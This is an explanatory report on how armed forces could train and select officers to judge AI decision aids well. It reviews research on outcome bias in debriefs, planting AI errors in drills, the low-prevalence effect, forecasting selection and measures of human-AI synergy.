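For the same dose and the same harm, every group rated the doctor who had followed the AI higher on average, though some of the German differences could be due to chance. Among Americans, the advantage fell from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 in 2023. Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings in every group, because they had gone against both the AI and normal practice.

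A correct AI also makes a human mistake look worse. Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Some of this increase is reasonable, since a radiologist who sees an alarm has more reason to look again. But telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced the blame, so they may otherwise have assumed that it was almost never wrong.

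These results suggest that trainees who expect blame after a bad result would learn to accept the aid's advice, especially when it matches doctrine. None of the studies involved officers or instructors. They also included no cases that ended well, so they measure blame after harm, not outcome bias itself. The German doctors are the closest match to an instructor because they were judging a member of their own profession. They were more lenient than the public, but they also gave their lowest ratings to doctors who rejected standard advice.

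Officers could instead feel pressure to override advice if instructors notice only the bad advice they followed, because needless overrides, such as unnecessary detours, are seldom noticed. Organizations may also have reasons for caution. Researchers at Cambridge found that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible for harm when AI was involved, although less so if doctors had worked actively with the AI.

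Officers may judge themselves differently from how others judge them. In *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019), people who imagined following advice that turned out badly felt less responsible when the advice came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. Onlookers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) were slightly less willing to shift responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. An officer who accepts wrong advice from an AI might therefore blame the machine, while the instructor blames the officer.

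### What an instructor's debrief can do

Trainees should write down their decision, their reason and the probability that the advice is right before anyone reveals the result, because people often misremember their earlier judgments once they think they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

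A written reason may also make the grader fairer. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and others that found less outcome bias when attention was drawn to the decision maker's intentions before the evaluation. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later study in which 75 percent of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read a scan once, compared with 53 percent for one who had read it twice. Evidence of care seems to reduce blame for the same bad result. But a record alone is not enough to prevent outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's students knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew and were still biased.

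The most reliable safeguard is to grade the decision before the grader learns the result. Suppose that acting on an error is four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, so that officers should accept advice only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. An officer accepts a cable summary and writes "85 percent, short cable, no time to open the original." Without knowing whether the summary was right, a grader can check three things:

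- whether 85 percent fits the aid's record on short cables
- whether accepting was the right choice at that probability
- whether the officer really had no time to look

None of these studies tested hidden-outcome grading in a military debrief. The argument for it is that graders can't be swayed by a result they don't know, and weaker measures often fail. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome had little effect, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review, concludes that warnings about the bias don't help much either. The drawback is that the exercise needs graders who haven't seen the answers, or instructors who write down their grades before they look at the answers.

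After the result is known, the instructor can still ask how the case might have turned out differently. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note that several researchers have neutralized hindsight bias by prompting people to consider other outcomes, though it is less clear whether people learn to do this unprompted. The instructor can also state how often the aid is wrong on that type of case. AZmed, a company that sells AI radiology software, reports on its page *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that in the brain-bleed experiment, 72.9 percent of jurors held the radiologist liable for missing what the AI had found, compared with 48.8 percent when jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false.

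### Why a score can still use outcomes

Scored feedback may seem to conflict with this advice, because the Brier score also depends on the outcome. If an officer gives the aid's advice an 80 percent chance of being right, the score is 0.04 when the advice is right and 0.64 when it is wrong. An instructor who treated the 0.64 as a grade for that decision would be showing outcome bias, because the officer did the same thing in the cases that scored 0.04.

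An average score over many cases is informative because luck tends to cancel out. A proper score rewards honesty only on average, so it measures how well a person judges a whole set of cases. Intelligence agencies that grade analysts on process avoid the problem of luck, but they still need results to learn whether the process works.

An officer can still learn something about the aid from a single outcome. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck, replacing the card each time. Each draw tells you something about the deck only if you don't already know its mix of red and black cards. An officer who has seen a new aid get 8 of 10 answers right should lower their estimate of its accuracy from 80 to 73 percent if the next answer is wrong. After 400 right answers out of 500, the same error should lower the estimate only to 79.8 percent.

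Trainers should therefore show trainees the right answer after every case, because trainees can't learn where the aid goes wrong without it. Trainers should grade each decision before they reveal the answer, and draw conclusions from the scores only after a long run of cases.

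## How often the AI aid should be wrong in training

Officers can't learn to recognize an AI aid's errors without seeing some. If the aid errs in 5 percent of cases, a drill of 30 cases will contain 1.5 errors on average, and about one trainee in five will see none. Trainers can add more by deliberately planting wrong advice among the training cases, a method called error injection. But trainees may then conclude that the aid is wrong far more often than it is.

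Laboratory researchers mostly use AI aids with high error rates. The two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were wrong 29 and 36 percent of the time, so people saw about nine or eleven errors in 30 cases. Li and Steyvers used an AI that was wrong half the time.

It takes many errors to measure how well a trainee detects them. Suppose one trainee catches 80 percent of the aid's errors and another catches 50 percent. Each must see about 19 errors before the gap between their detection rates is twice its standard error. The table shows how long it takes to see that many errors at 20 cases an hour.

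| Share of advice that is wrong | Cases needed for 19 errors | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 19 |
| 10% | 190 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 95 | 5 |
| 30% | 63 | 3 |

If the second trainee caught 65 percent of the AI's errors instead of 50 percent, each trainee would need to see about 69 errors, which would take about 1,380 cases with an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time.

### What a warning sign means at different error rates

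Suppose trainers plant errors until 30 percent of the advice is wrong, and officers learn a genuine warning sign, such as a cable summary that gives no dates. The sign appears in half of the wrong summaries and a tenth of the right ones, so it is five times as likely with wrong advice. In the field, only 5 percent of the advice is wrong. Here is what 1,000 summaries would contain:

| | Training | Field |
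|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries with the sign | 150 of 300 | 25 of 50 |
| Right summaries with the sign | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
| Chance that a summary with the sign is wrong | 68% | 21% |
| Chance that a summary without the sign is wrong | 19% | 3% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in one step, by multiplying the odds of an error before seeing the sign by five, the strength of the sign. In training, the odds become 30/70 × 5, or about 2.1, which is a probability of 68 percent. In the field, they become 5/95 × 5, or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21 percent.

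If acting on a wrong summary and rejecting a right one are equally bad, an officer should override summaries with the sign in training but accept them in the field. In training, overriding them reduces mistakes from 300 to 220 compared with accepting every summary. In the field, it raises mistakes from 50 to 120, because the officer rejects 95 right summaries and still acts on 25 wrong ones. When 5 percent of summaries are wrong, a sign would have to be more than 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong summary as with a right one to justify an override by itself. A weaker sign is enough if acting on a wrong summary is much worse than rejecting a right one.

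The officer has still correctly learned that the sign is five times as common in wrong summaries as in correct ones. It remains a good guide to which original cables to open, because summaries with the sign are wrong about four times as often as average.

### The prevalence effect

Training at the true error rate avoids this distortion, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which visual search researchers call the prevalence effect. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that imitated baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of targets when one bag in two contained a target, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues reasoned that people who keep finding nothing start giving up sooner on each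 search.

Rarer targets can be harder to find. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in a search game spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, so the prevalence effect is mostly a shift in bias. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat inflated.

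Feedback after every trial was associated with a shift about one standard deviation larger than with no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. This complicates reliance training, because officers need to see the right answer after each case to learn which signs predict errors, but at a realistic error rate those answers will mostly confirm that the aid was right. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar argument about everyday AI use, where satisfactory results build reliance and severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

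Some of this shift is sensible. An officer whose aid is wrong 5 percent of the time should demand more evidence before overriding it than one whose aid is wrong 30 percent of the time. The shift becomes dangerous when missing an error is far worse than a false alarm, or when officers stop looking before they reach the evidence.

### Planted threats in baggage screening

Software at many airports already adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags during normal work, and screeners get feedback on whether they caught them. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these planted threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

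Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find the real ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, followed by feedback, raised detection in the original 250, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a later experiment with two target letters, planting helped people find the letter planted more often, even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. If so, trainers can't remove the false base rate without losing some of the improvement in detection.

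Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

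Madhavan and colleagues studied the effects of training with too many targets. Students searched 400 X-ray images of bags for weapons (sharp glass objects and metal tools), with feedback after each bag. They then searched 100 more bags, of which 20 percent contained a weapon. Nobody told them how common weapons were at either stage. In one study the test used the same weapons as the training, and in another it used new ones. The table shows how often students reported a weapon in a harmless bag during the test.

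| Training bags with a weapon | Same weapons in the test | New weapons in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 42% |
| 50% | 4% | 19% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |

The differences with familiar weapons could be due to chance. With new weapons, students who had found a weapon in every training bag flagged two-fifths of the harmless bags. They also caught more weapons than the other students, but they had seen five times as many in training as the 20 percent group. In a third study, everyone saw 100 weapons in training. The advantage in detection disappeared, but the extra false alarms remained. This suggests that detection depends on how many targets people have seen, while false alarms depend on how common those targets were.

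### A field experiment on the mix of feedback cases

The closest test of the trainers' dilemma comes from a medical labeling app, where people compete for small prizes by classifying images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users in four groups judge whether white blood cells were blasts, with each user judging at least 200 images. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20 percent of these were blasts in every group. The other third came with the right answer and determined who won. Blasts made up 20 percent of these feedback images in two of the groups and 50 percent in the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other stated probabilities.

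Epping and colleagues then looked only at the images without feedback. When 20 percent of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35 to 40 percent of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 10 to 15 percent of the other cells. When 50 percent of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer. The app's users were assigned to groups at random, so the difference came from the feedback images.

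More balanced error rates can mean more errors in total. Among 100 cells with 20 blasts, the 20 percent feedback group would make about 7.5 misses and 10 false alarms, using the middle of each range. If balanced feedback brought both rates to, say, 25 percent, people would make 5 misses and 20 false alarms, and total errors would rise from 17.5 to 25. The change would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

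Epping and colleagues also tried to reduce misses by using people's answers on the feedback images to correct the probabilities they stated for the rest. In the 20 percent condition, correcting each person's probabilities separately raised misses to about 60 percent. But when they averaged the corrected probabilities of nine people and then corrected the average too, misses fell to about 9 percent and false alarms to about 3 percent. A staff could try the same method with several officers' estimates of the probability that a piece of advice is wrong.

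The experiment is only an analogy for planted AI errors, because its participants judged cells without AI advice. Unlike a blast in an image, an AI error comes from a source that the officer will consult again, so planted errors can change the officer's trust in that source, even on tasks where it does well. The feedback images also came from the same collection as the others, so the question of whether planted cases look like real ones did not arise. 20 percent is still four times the error rate of an aid that is right 95 percent of the time.

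### Planted AI errors and trust in the aid

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, and kept 26 of these as valid errors. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors. If one planted error and one sound score were picked at random, the experts' agreement rating would be higher for the sound score about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

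The experts could therefore detect many of the errors, but they were using an unusually bad version of the aid. Only six of the 86 unaltered scores, or 7 percent, were more than one point away from the researchers' reference answer. Planting errors raised the share of wrong scores to around 30 percent. Dong and colleagues did not test how the experts would treat the original AI afterwards, or whether practice improved their detection of errors.

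Experiencing an aid's failures seems to affect people more than being warned about them. Trattner cites a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. More checking is useful when there is time, but failures can also make people less willing to accept good advice. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people deferred to the model much less often after half of its earlier advice had been wrong. That drop was reasonable because the model's advice had been poor, but if trainers plant the errors, officers may come to distrust an aid that is much better than the one they practiced with.

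### Comparing training designs

#### Realistic rates with many cases

Training at the true error rate gives officers an accurate idea of the aid and, over enough cases, plenty of errors to learn from. The third study by Madhavan and colleagues supports this approach, because the number of weapons seemed to matter more for detection than how common they were. But officers would need 19 hours of drills to see 19 errors, which is a lot to ask, and if they spread the drills over several months, a new model may arrive before they finish. The prevalence effect may also make them less likely to notice the errors.

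#### Enriched blocks followed by realistic ones

Officers could practice first on a block of cases where the AI aid is often wrong, then on a block where it errs at its true rate. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. The screeners became better at spotting them, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where weapons were rare again.

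For airports, this is good news. For officers, a lasting increase in suspicion is a problem if they override more advice than they should, so the realistic block has to be long enough to correct it. Trattner's model of checking gives a rough idea of how long. In the model, people's belief about an aid's reliability is

(κ × stated reliability + right answers seen) / (κ + answers seen)

where κ is the number of observed answers that the stated figure is worth to them. Suppose trainers tell an officer that the aid is right 95 percent of the time, and this counts for as much as 20 answers. After 100 enriched cases with 70 right answers, the officer will believe that the aid is right 74 percent of the time. Even after another 400 cases at the true rate, this belief will have risen only to 90 percent. The model is a simplification, and the value of κ here is only an example.

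#### Telling trainees the true rate

The calculation assumes that the officer treats planted errors as evidence about the aid. Trainers could prevent this by telling officers that the errors are planted and how often the aid is wrong in normal use. In an earlier study that Epping and colleagues re-analyzed, students were told before each block what share of the cells would be blasts, and they received no feedback during the main task. They still missed more blasts when blasts were rarer and raised more false alarms when blasts were common, so people can adjust without feedback. But the blasts also appeared at the announced rate, whereas officers would have to practice with one error rate and remember another.

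People often underuse a base rate even when they know it. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those with a positive result have it, yet many doctors give a figure close to 80. Some researchers recommend counts instead of percentages. Trainers could tell officers that 25 of 120 summaries with a warning sign will be wrong in the field, which would spare them the calculation.

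#### Correcting scores for the changed rate

Trainers can also calculate how well a trainee would do at the AI's true error rate. Suppose a trainee rejects 70 percent of wrong advice and accepts 85 percent of right advice.

| | Training, 30% wrong | Field, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's correct decisions | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Correct decisions from accepting everything | 70% | 95% |

The trainee does 10.5 points better in training than someone who accepts all the AI's advice, but in the field the same behavior would do almost 11 points worse than accepting everything. It would be better in the field only if acting on an error were more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

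Trainers could discourage needless overrides during the drill by changing the points. The odds that advice is wrong are 30/70 in training and 5/95 in the field, so they are about 8.1 times as high in training. If a needless override loses 8.1 times as many points as it normally would, the decision with the best expected score in training is also the best one in the field. Trainees may find such a heavy penalty arbitrary unless they know the reason for it. Trainers who collect probabilities can make the same correction by converting the officer's stated probability of an error to odds and dividing by 8.1, which lowers a 68 percent probability to 21 percent.

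Epping and colleagues advise organizations to keep two sets of cases, one for feedback, with whatever mix helps people learn, and one for measurement, with the true rate. Officers would practice on cases with extra AI errors, with the true error rate announced and the points adjusted, and then take a test at the true rate. A 5 percent error rate gives too few errors to grade one officer's detection, but 30 officers who each judge 40 cases would together face about 60 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the group's detection. None of these experiments tested this full combination.

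### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

All these corrections depend on planted errors showing the same signs as real ones. Suppose the missing dates appear in half of the planted errors but only a fifth of the aid's own errors. In the field, the sign is then twice as likely in a wrong summary as in a correct one, instead of five times as likely, and a summary with the sign has about a 10 percent chance of being wrong instead of 21. Telling the officers the true error rate won't fix this, because they have learned to treat the sign as stronger evidence of error than it is.

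Airports have had this problem with the fake threats that software adds to screeners' images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats added to a bag. The researchers warn that screeners might start looking for these flaws instead of weapons.

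Invented AI errors could have similar flaws. A trainer who changes a date in a summary may forget to change a later sentence that implies the original date, whereas an aid that misread the cable might get both wrong. If 34 percent of planted errors had such flaws, and an officer caught 90 percent of those but only 50 percent of the others, the officer's overall rate would be about 64 percent, which would overstate how often the officer catches errors without such flaws.

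Planted errors can also be too easy to verify. Dong and colleagues removed errors that experts could not check using the video alone, which made the experiment fairer but left out mistakes that take outside knowledge to recognize. Planted errors can also be too similar to one another. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two target letters, participants did not get better at detecting the other. Similarly, officers who practice only on wrong dates may not get better at noticing when the summary leaves out a restriction.

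Trainers can avoid inventing errors by collecting the aid's real ones and including them in training more often than they occur in actual use. At a 5 percent error rate, someone would have to check about 1,200 summaries against the original cables to find 60 errors. That is a lot of work to repeat for each new model, and the collection will lack any errors the checkers missed, which are probably among the hardest to spot.

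## Selecting people who rely well on AI or training them to

An armed force could look for officers who already judge AI advice well instead of training every officer to do it. The Good Judgment Project tried both approaches in forecasting by testing a training module and, each year, picking out its most accurate forecasters.

### How much of a superforecaster's advantage is talent

Each year the project put the top 2 percent of its forecasters, the superforecasters, in elite teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed highly accurate year after year, over hundreds of questions. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year. AI Impacts reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters,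 the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

A correlation of 0.65 is too low to explain why so many kept their status. If accuracy followed a bell curve, only about 27 percent of the top 2 percent would place there again. Real scores don't fit a bell curve exactly, but the elite teams probably helped too. Their members were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask each other questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Because the project put its best forecasters together, we can't tell how they would have done in ordinary teams.

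Elite teams beat the project's prediction markets by 15 to 30 percent, and the markets beat ordinary teams by about 20 percent. If these percentages refer to Brier scores, as AI Impacts thinks, elite teams scored 32 to 44 percent better than ordinary ones. The training module improved individuals' scores by much less, but the elite teams' advantage came from a combination of talent, good teammates, effort and experience. Experience alone probably added little, since untrained forecasters did no better in their second year than newcomers. Mellers and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created."

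### Short tests of forecasting skill

Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, according to *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023). Measuring it in a year-long tournament is slow, but tests taken beforehand also help identify good forecasters. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), intelligence consistently predicted who would forecast well.

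*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. It combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions, so part of the score can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. Skill at using base rates and at revising beliefs by Bayes' rule predicted accuracy even among people of similar general intelligence. The top 20 percent of test takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But a third of superforecasters scored outside the top quarter, so an agency that hired only from that group would turn them away.

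Officers need the same two skills to work out what a warning sign means when an AI aid is rarely wrong. Nobody seems to have checked whether such a test also predicts who will rely well on AI.

### Skill at working with AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) separated people's skill at working with AI from their skill at working alone. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered at least three questions alone and nine with a language model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

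In their statistical model, a person's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and it gives each question a difficulty for each condition. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, which rises to 73 percent if their ability is one unit higher. This model predicted answers that were not used to fit it better than a model with a single ability per person.

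People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The higher figure is probably more accurate because six questions measure solo ability more precisely than three. Even then, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38 percent of the variation in people's ability with AI was unrelated to their ability alone. An armed force that selected people for how well they plan alone would therefore miss some of those who work best with AI.

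This ability includes asking the model good questions as well as knowing when to believe it. People whose prompts showed more attention to what the model knew did better with AI, but not reliably better alone. Each person also got better responses on questions where they paid more of this attention. Such attention may be a habit that training can encourage, although Riedl and Weidmann can't show that it caused the better results.

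They also analyzed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice without any conversation, a setup closer to accepting or overriding a recommendation. People differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how well they judged its answers, so the best person to select can depend on how accurate the AI is. Suppose Officer X accepts 95 percent of right advice and 60 percent of wrong advice, while Officer Y accepts 80 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice.

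| Share of advice that is right | Officer X's correct decisions | Officer Y's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 80% |

Officer Y is better at telling right advice from wrong, but Officer X does better with the more accurate aid if following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice. A selection test that used a much less accurate aid than the real one would pick the wrong officer.

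None of this shows that good reliance is a stable trait. Each person in the main experiment used only one model, and the data don't show whether the same people would do well months later. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because the typical uncertainty in the estimate of one person's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the spread of ability among people (0.85).

### Ability, beliefs and calibration

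A person's calibration about their own answers may also predict how well they use AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 online participants how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two-thirds of them saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than 94 percent of people working alone, and seeing its estimates raised average accuracy from about 65 to 72 percent. Still, 68 percent of those who had its help would have done better by copying it every time.

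Caplin and colleagues measured each person's ability and calibration on photographs without AI advice, then looked at their accuracy on the other photographs. They defined calibration as how close a person's average confidence was to their accuracy. The table shows how much accuracy rose with each standard deviation of ability or calibration.

| One standard deviation more | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
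|---|---|---|
| Ability | +4.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Calibration | +0.2 points | +1.5 points |

Calibration made almost no difference to people working alone, but it mattered nearly as much as ability for people working with AI. More confident people lost more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost more when it was wrong. People with low ability and good calibration gained the most from AI, almost 10 points. But someone choosing staff would want the people with the best final accuracy, and ability still contributed to that.

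Caplin and colleagues suggest calibration training as a cheaper alternative to improving people's skill at the task. Their measure depends only on average confidence, which can be corrected by lowering confidence uniformly, and calibration courses have done this fairly reliably. But Caplin and colleagues did not train anyone, and well-calibrated people may use AI well for reasons other than their calibration. Experiments that tried to correct people's views of their own ability have had mixed results.

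The pattern also appears among experts, though the effects are small. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analyzed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their average accuracy rose only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent with AI. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a percentage point more. When Martin measured calibration separately at each level of confidence, the association could have been due to chance.

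### Does knowing about AI help?

A 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that selecting officers who know more about AI than the average beginner could increase over-reliance on it. The researchers gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft identification task that West Point cadets later took. People with the least AI experience were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which leveled off among people who knew more.

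The cadets scored higher than the comparison group from the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), and they over-relied on AI less. But across individuals in both groups, Kahn and colleagues found that neither this index nor accuracy in the practice trials predicted over-reliance. They tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed the curved one found in the earlier survey.

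Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadet study suggests training against over-reliance could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." The results could also come from selection, because West Point chooses its cadets before it trains them and only 45 percent of those invited completed the survey.

### Using one score for both purposes

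A drill that records how often each officer accepts right and wrong advice could serve both training and selection, but selection requires a much more reliable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose officers make the right decision 80 percent of the time on average, and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points.

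| Cases per officer | Reliability | Hours at 20 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 20 |

Trainers can use a 40-case drill to find which errors a class misses, but using it to choose between two officers would be unfair.

Selection and training also call for different cases. A fair selection test gives everyone equally difficult cases and an AI aid with a realistic error rate. A good course adds errors to the AI's advice and gives each officer more practice on the kinds they miss. Feedback is essential in training, but during a test it changes the skill being measured.

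Officers will also behave differently when a job is at stake. In training, an officer should admit uncertainty and may learn by overriding a doubtful summary to see what happens, but a selection test gives the same officer reason to hide doubt and avoid experiments. Trainers could keep practice scores private, hold the selection test on another day and tell officers whether each session is practice or the test.

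A test before the course may also fail to show who will benefit from it. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the 44 percent of the reversed group who never learned had started with expectations similar to those of the people who did. Martin and Mandel found that open-minded thinking predicted good calibration but not improvement.

### Why a course for the lowest scorers looks effective

Armed forces may want to save money by training only the officers who do badly on a first test. Almost any course would then look effective because of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. Very low scores usually reflect bad luck as well as low skill, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur.

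Suppose 100 of the officers in the example take a 40-case test. The 20 lowest scorers will average about 69 percent, but their true accuracy will average about 76 percent. If they take a useless course and then another 40-case test, they will score about 76 percent, an apparent gain of 7 points. If the 20 highest scorers do the same, they will seem to get worse, falling from about 91 to 84 percent.

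With 400 cases in each test, the false gain for the lowest scorers would shrink to about 1 point. Trainers could also remove the bias by using one test to choose the officers and a separate one as the baseline. Martin similarly measured each radiologist's starting ability and improvement on different patients' X-rays. Otherwise, one unusually bad reading would have lowered the radiologist's measured starting ability and raised their measured improvement.

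The best check is to send a random half of the low scorers to the course and then retest both halves. Both benefit equally from regression to the mean, so any difference between them comes from the course or from chance. With ten officers in each half, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so trainers would need to combine results from several classes.

### What an armed force could do

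The benefit of selection depends on the number of candidates per job. The next table uses the 200-case test and assumes that it measures a lasting skill.

| Share of candidates chosen | Average advantage in true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 1.5 points |

Choosing ten officers from 100 would take 1,000 hours of testing. If the other 90 go on using AI in different jobs, the force gains nothing unless the ten chosen officers' jobs matter more. A five-hour course for all 100 would take 500 hours, and even a 1-point gain would help in every job. But the experiments on feedback give little reason to be confident that the course would improve discrimination.

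Armed forces also can't choose people for this skill alone. They select commanders for experience, leadership and many other qualities, and would rarely reject a good one for trusting an AI aid too much. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, far too many to select. Officers typically change posts every few years, so a unit can lose the people it selected, while a force that trains everyone will send trained replacements. Courses and selection tests can both go out of date when the model changes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends better design and procedures as well as training. Design and procedures can stay in place when people move.

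Selection makes the most sense for a few specialist jobs. A headquarters could appoint one or two officers to check the most important AI outputs, without changing how it chooses commanders. Training makes more sense for everyone else, especially on errors that trainers can describe and officers can recognize.

An armed force could combine training and selection by giving everyone a short course and choosing the checkers by their scores on a later test. It could retest the same officers six months later with a different model. If those who did well the first time did well again, the test would be measuring a lasting skill. If not, the force would do better to spend the testing hours on training.
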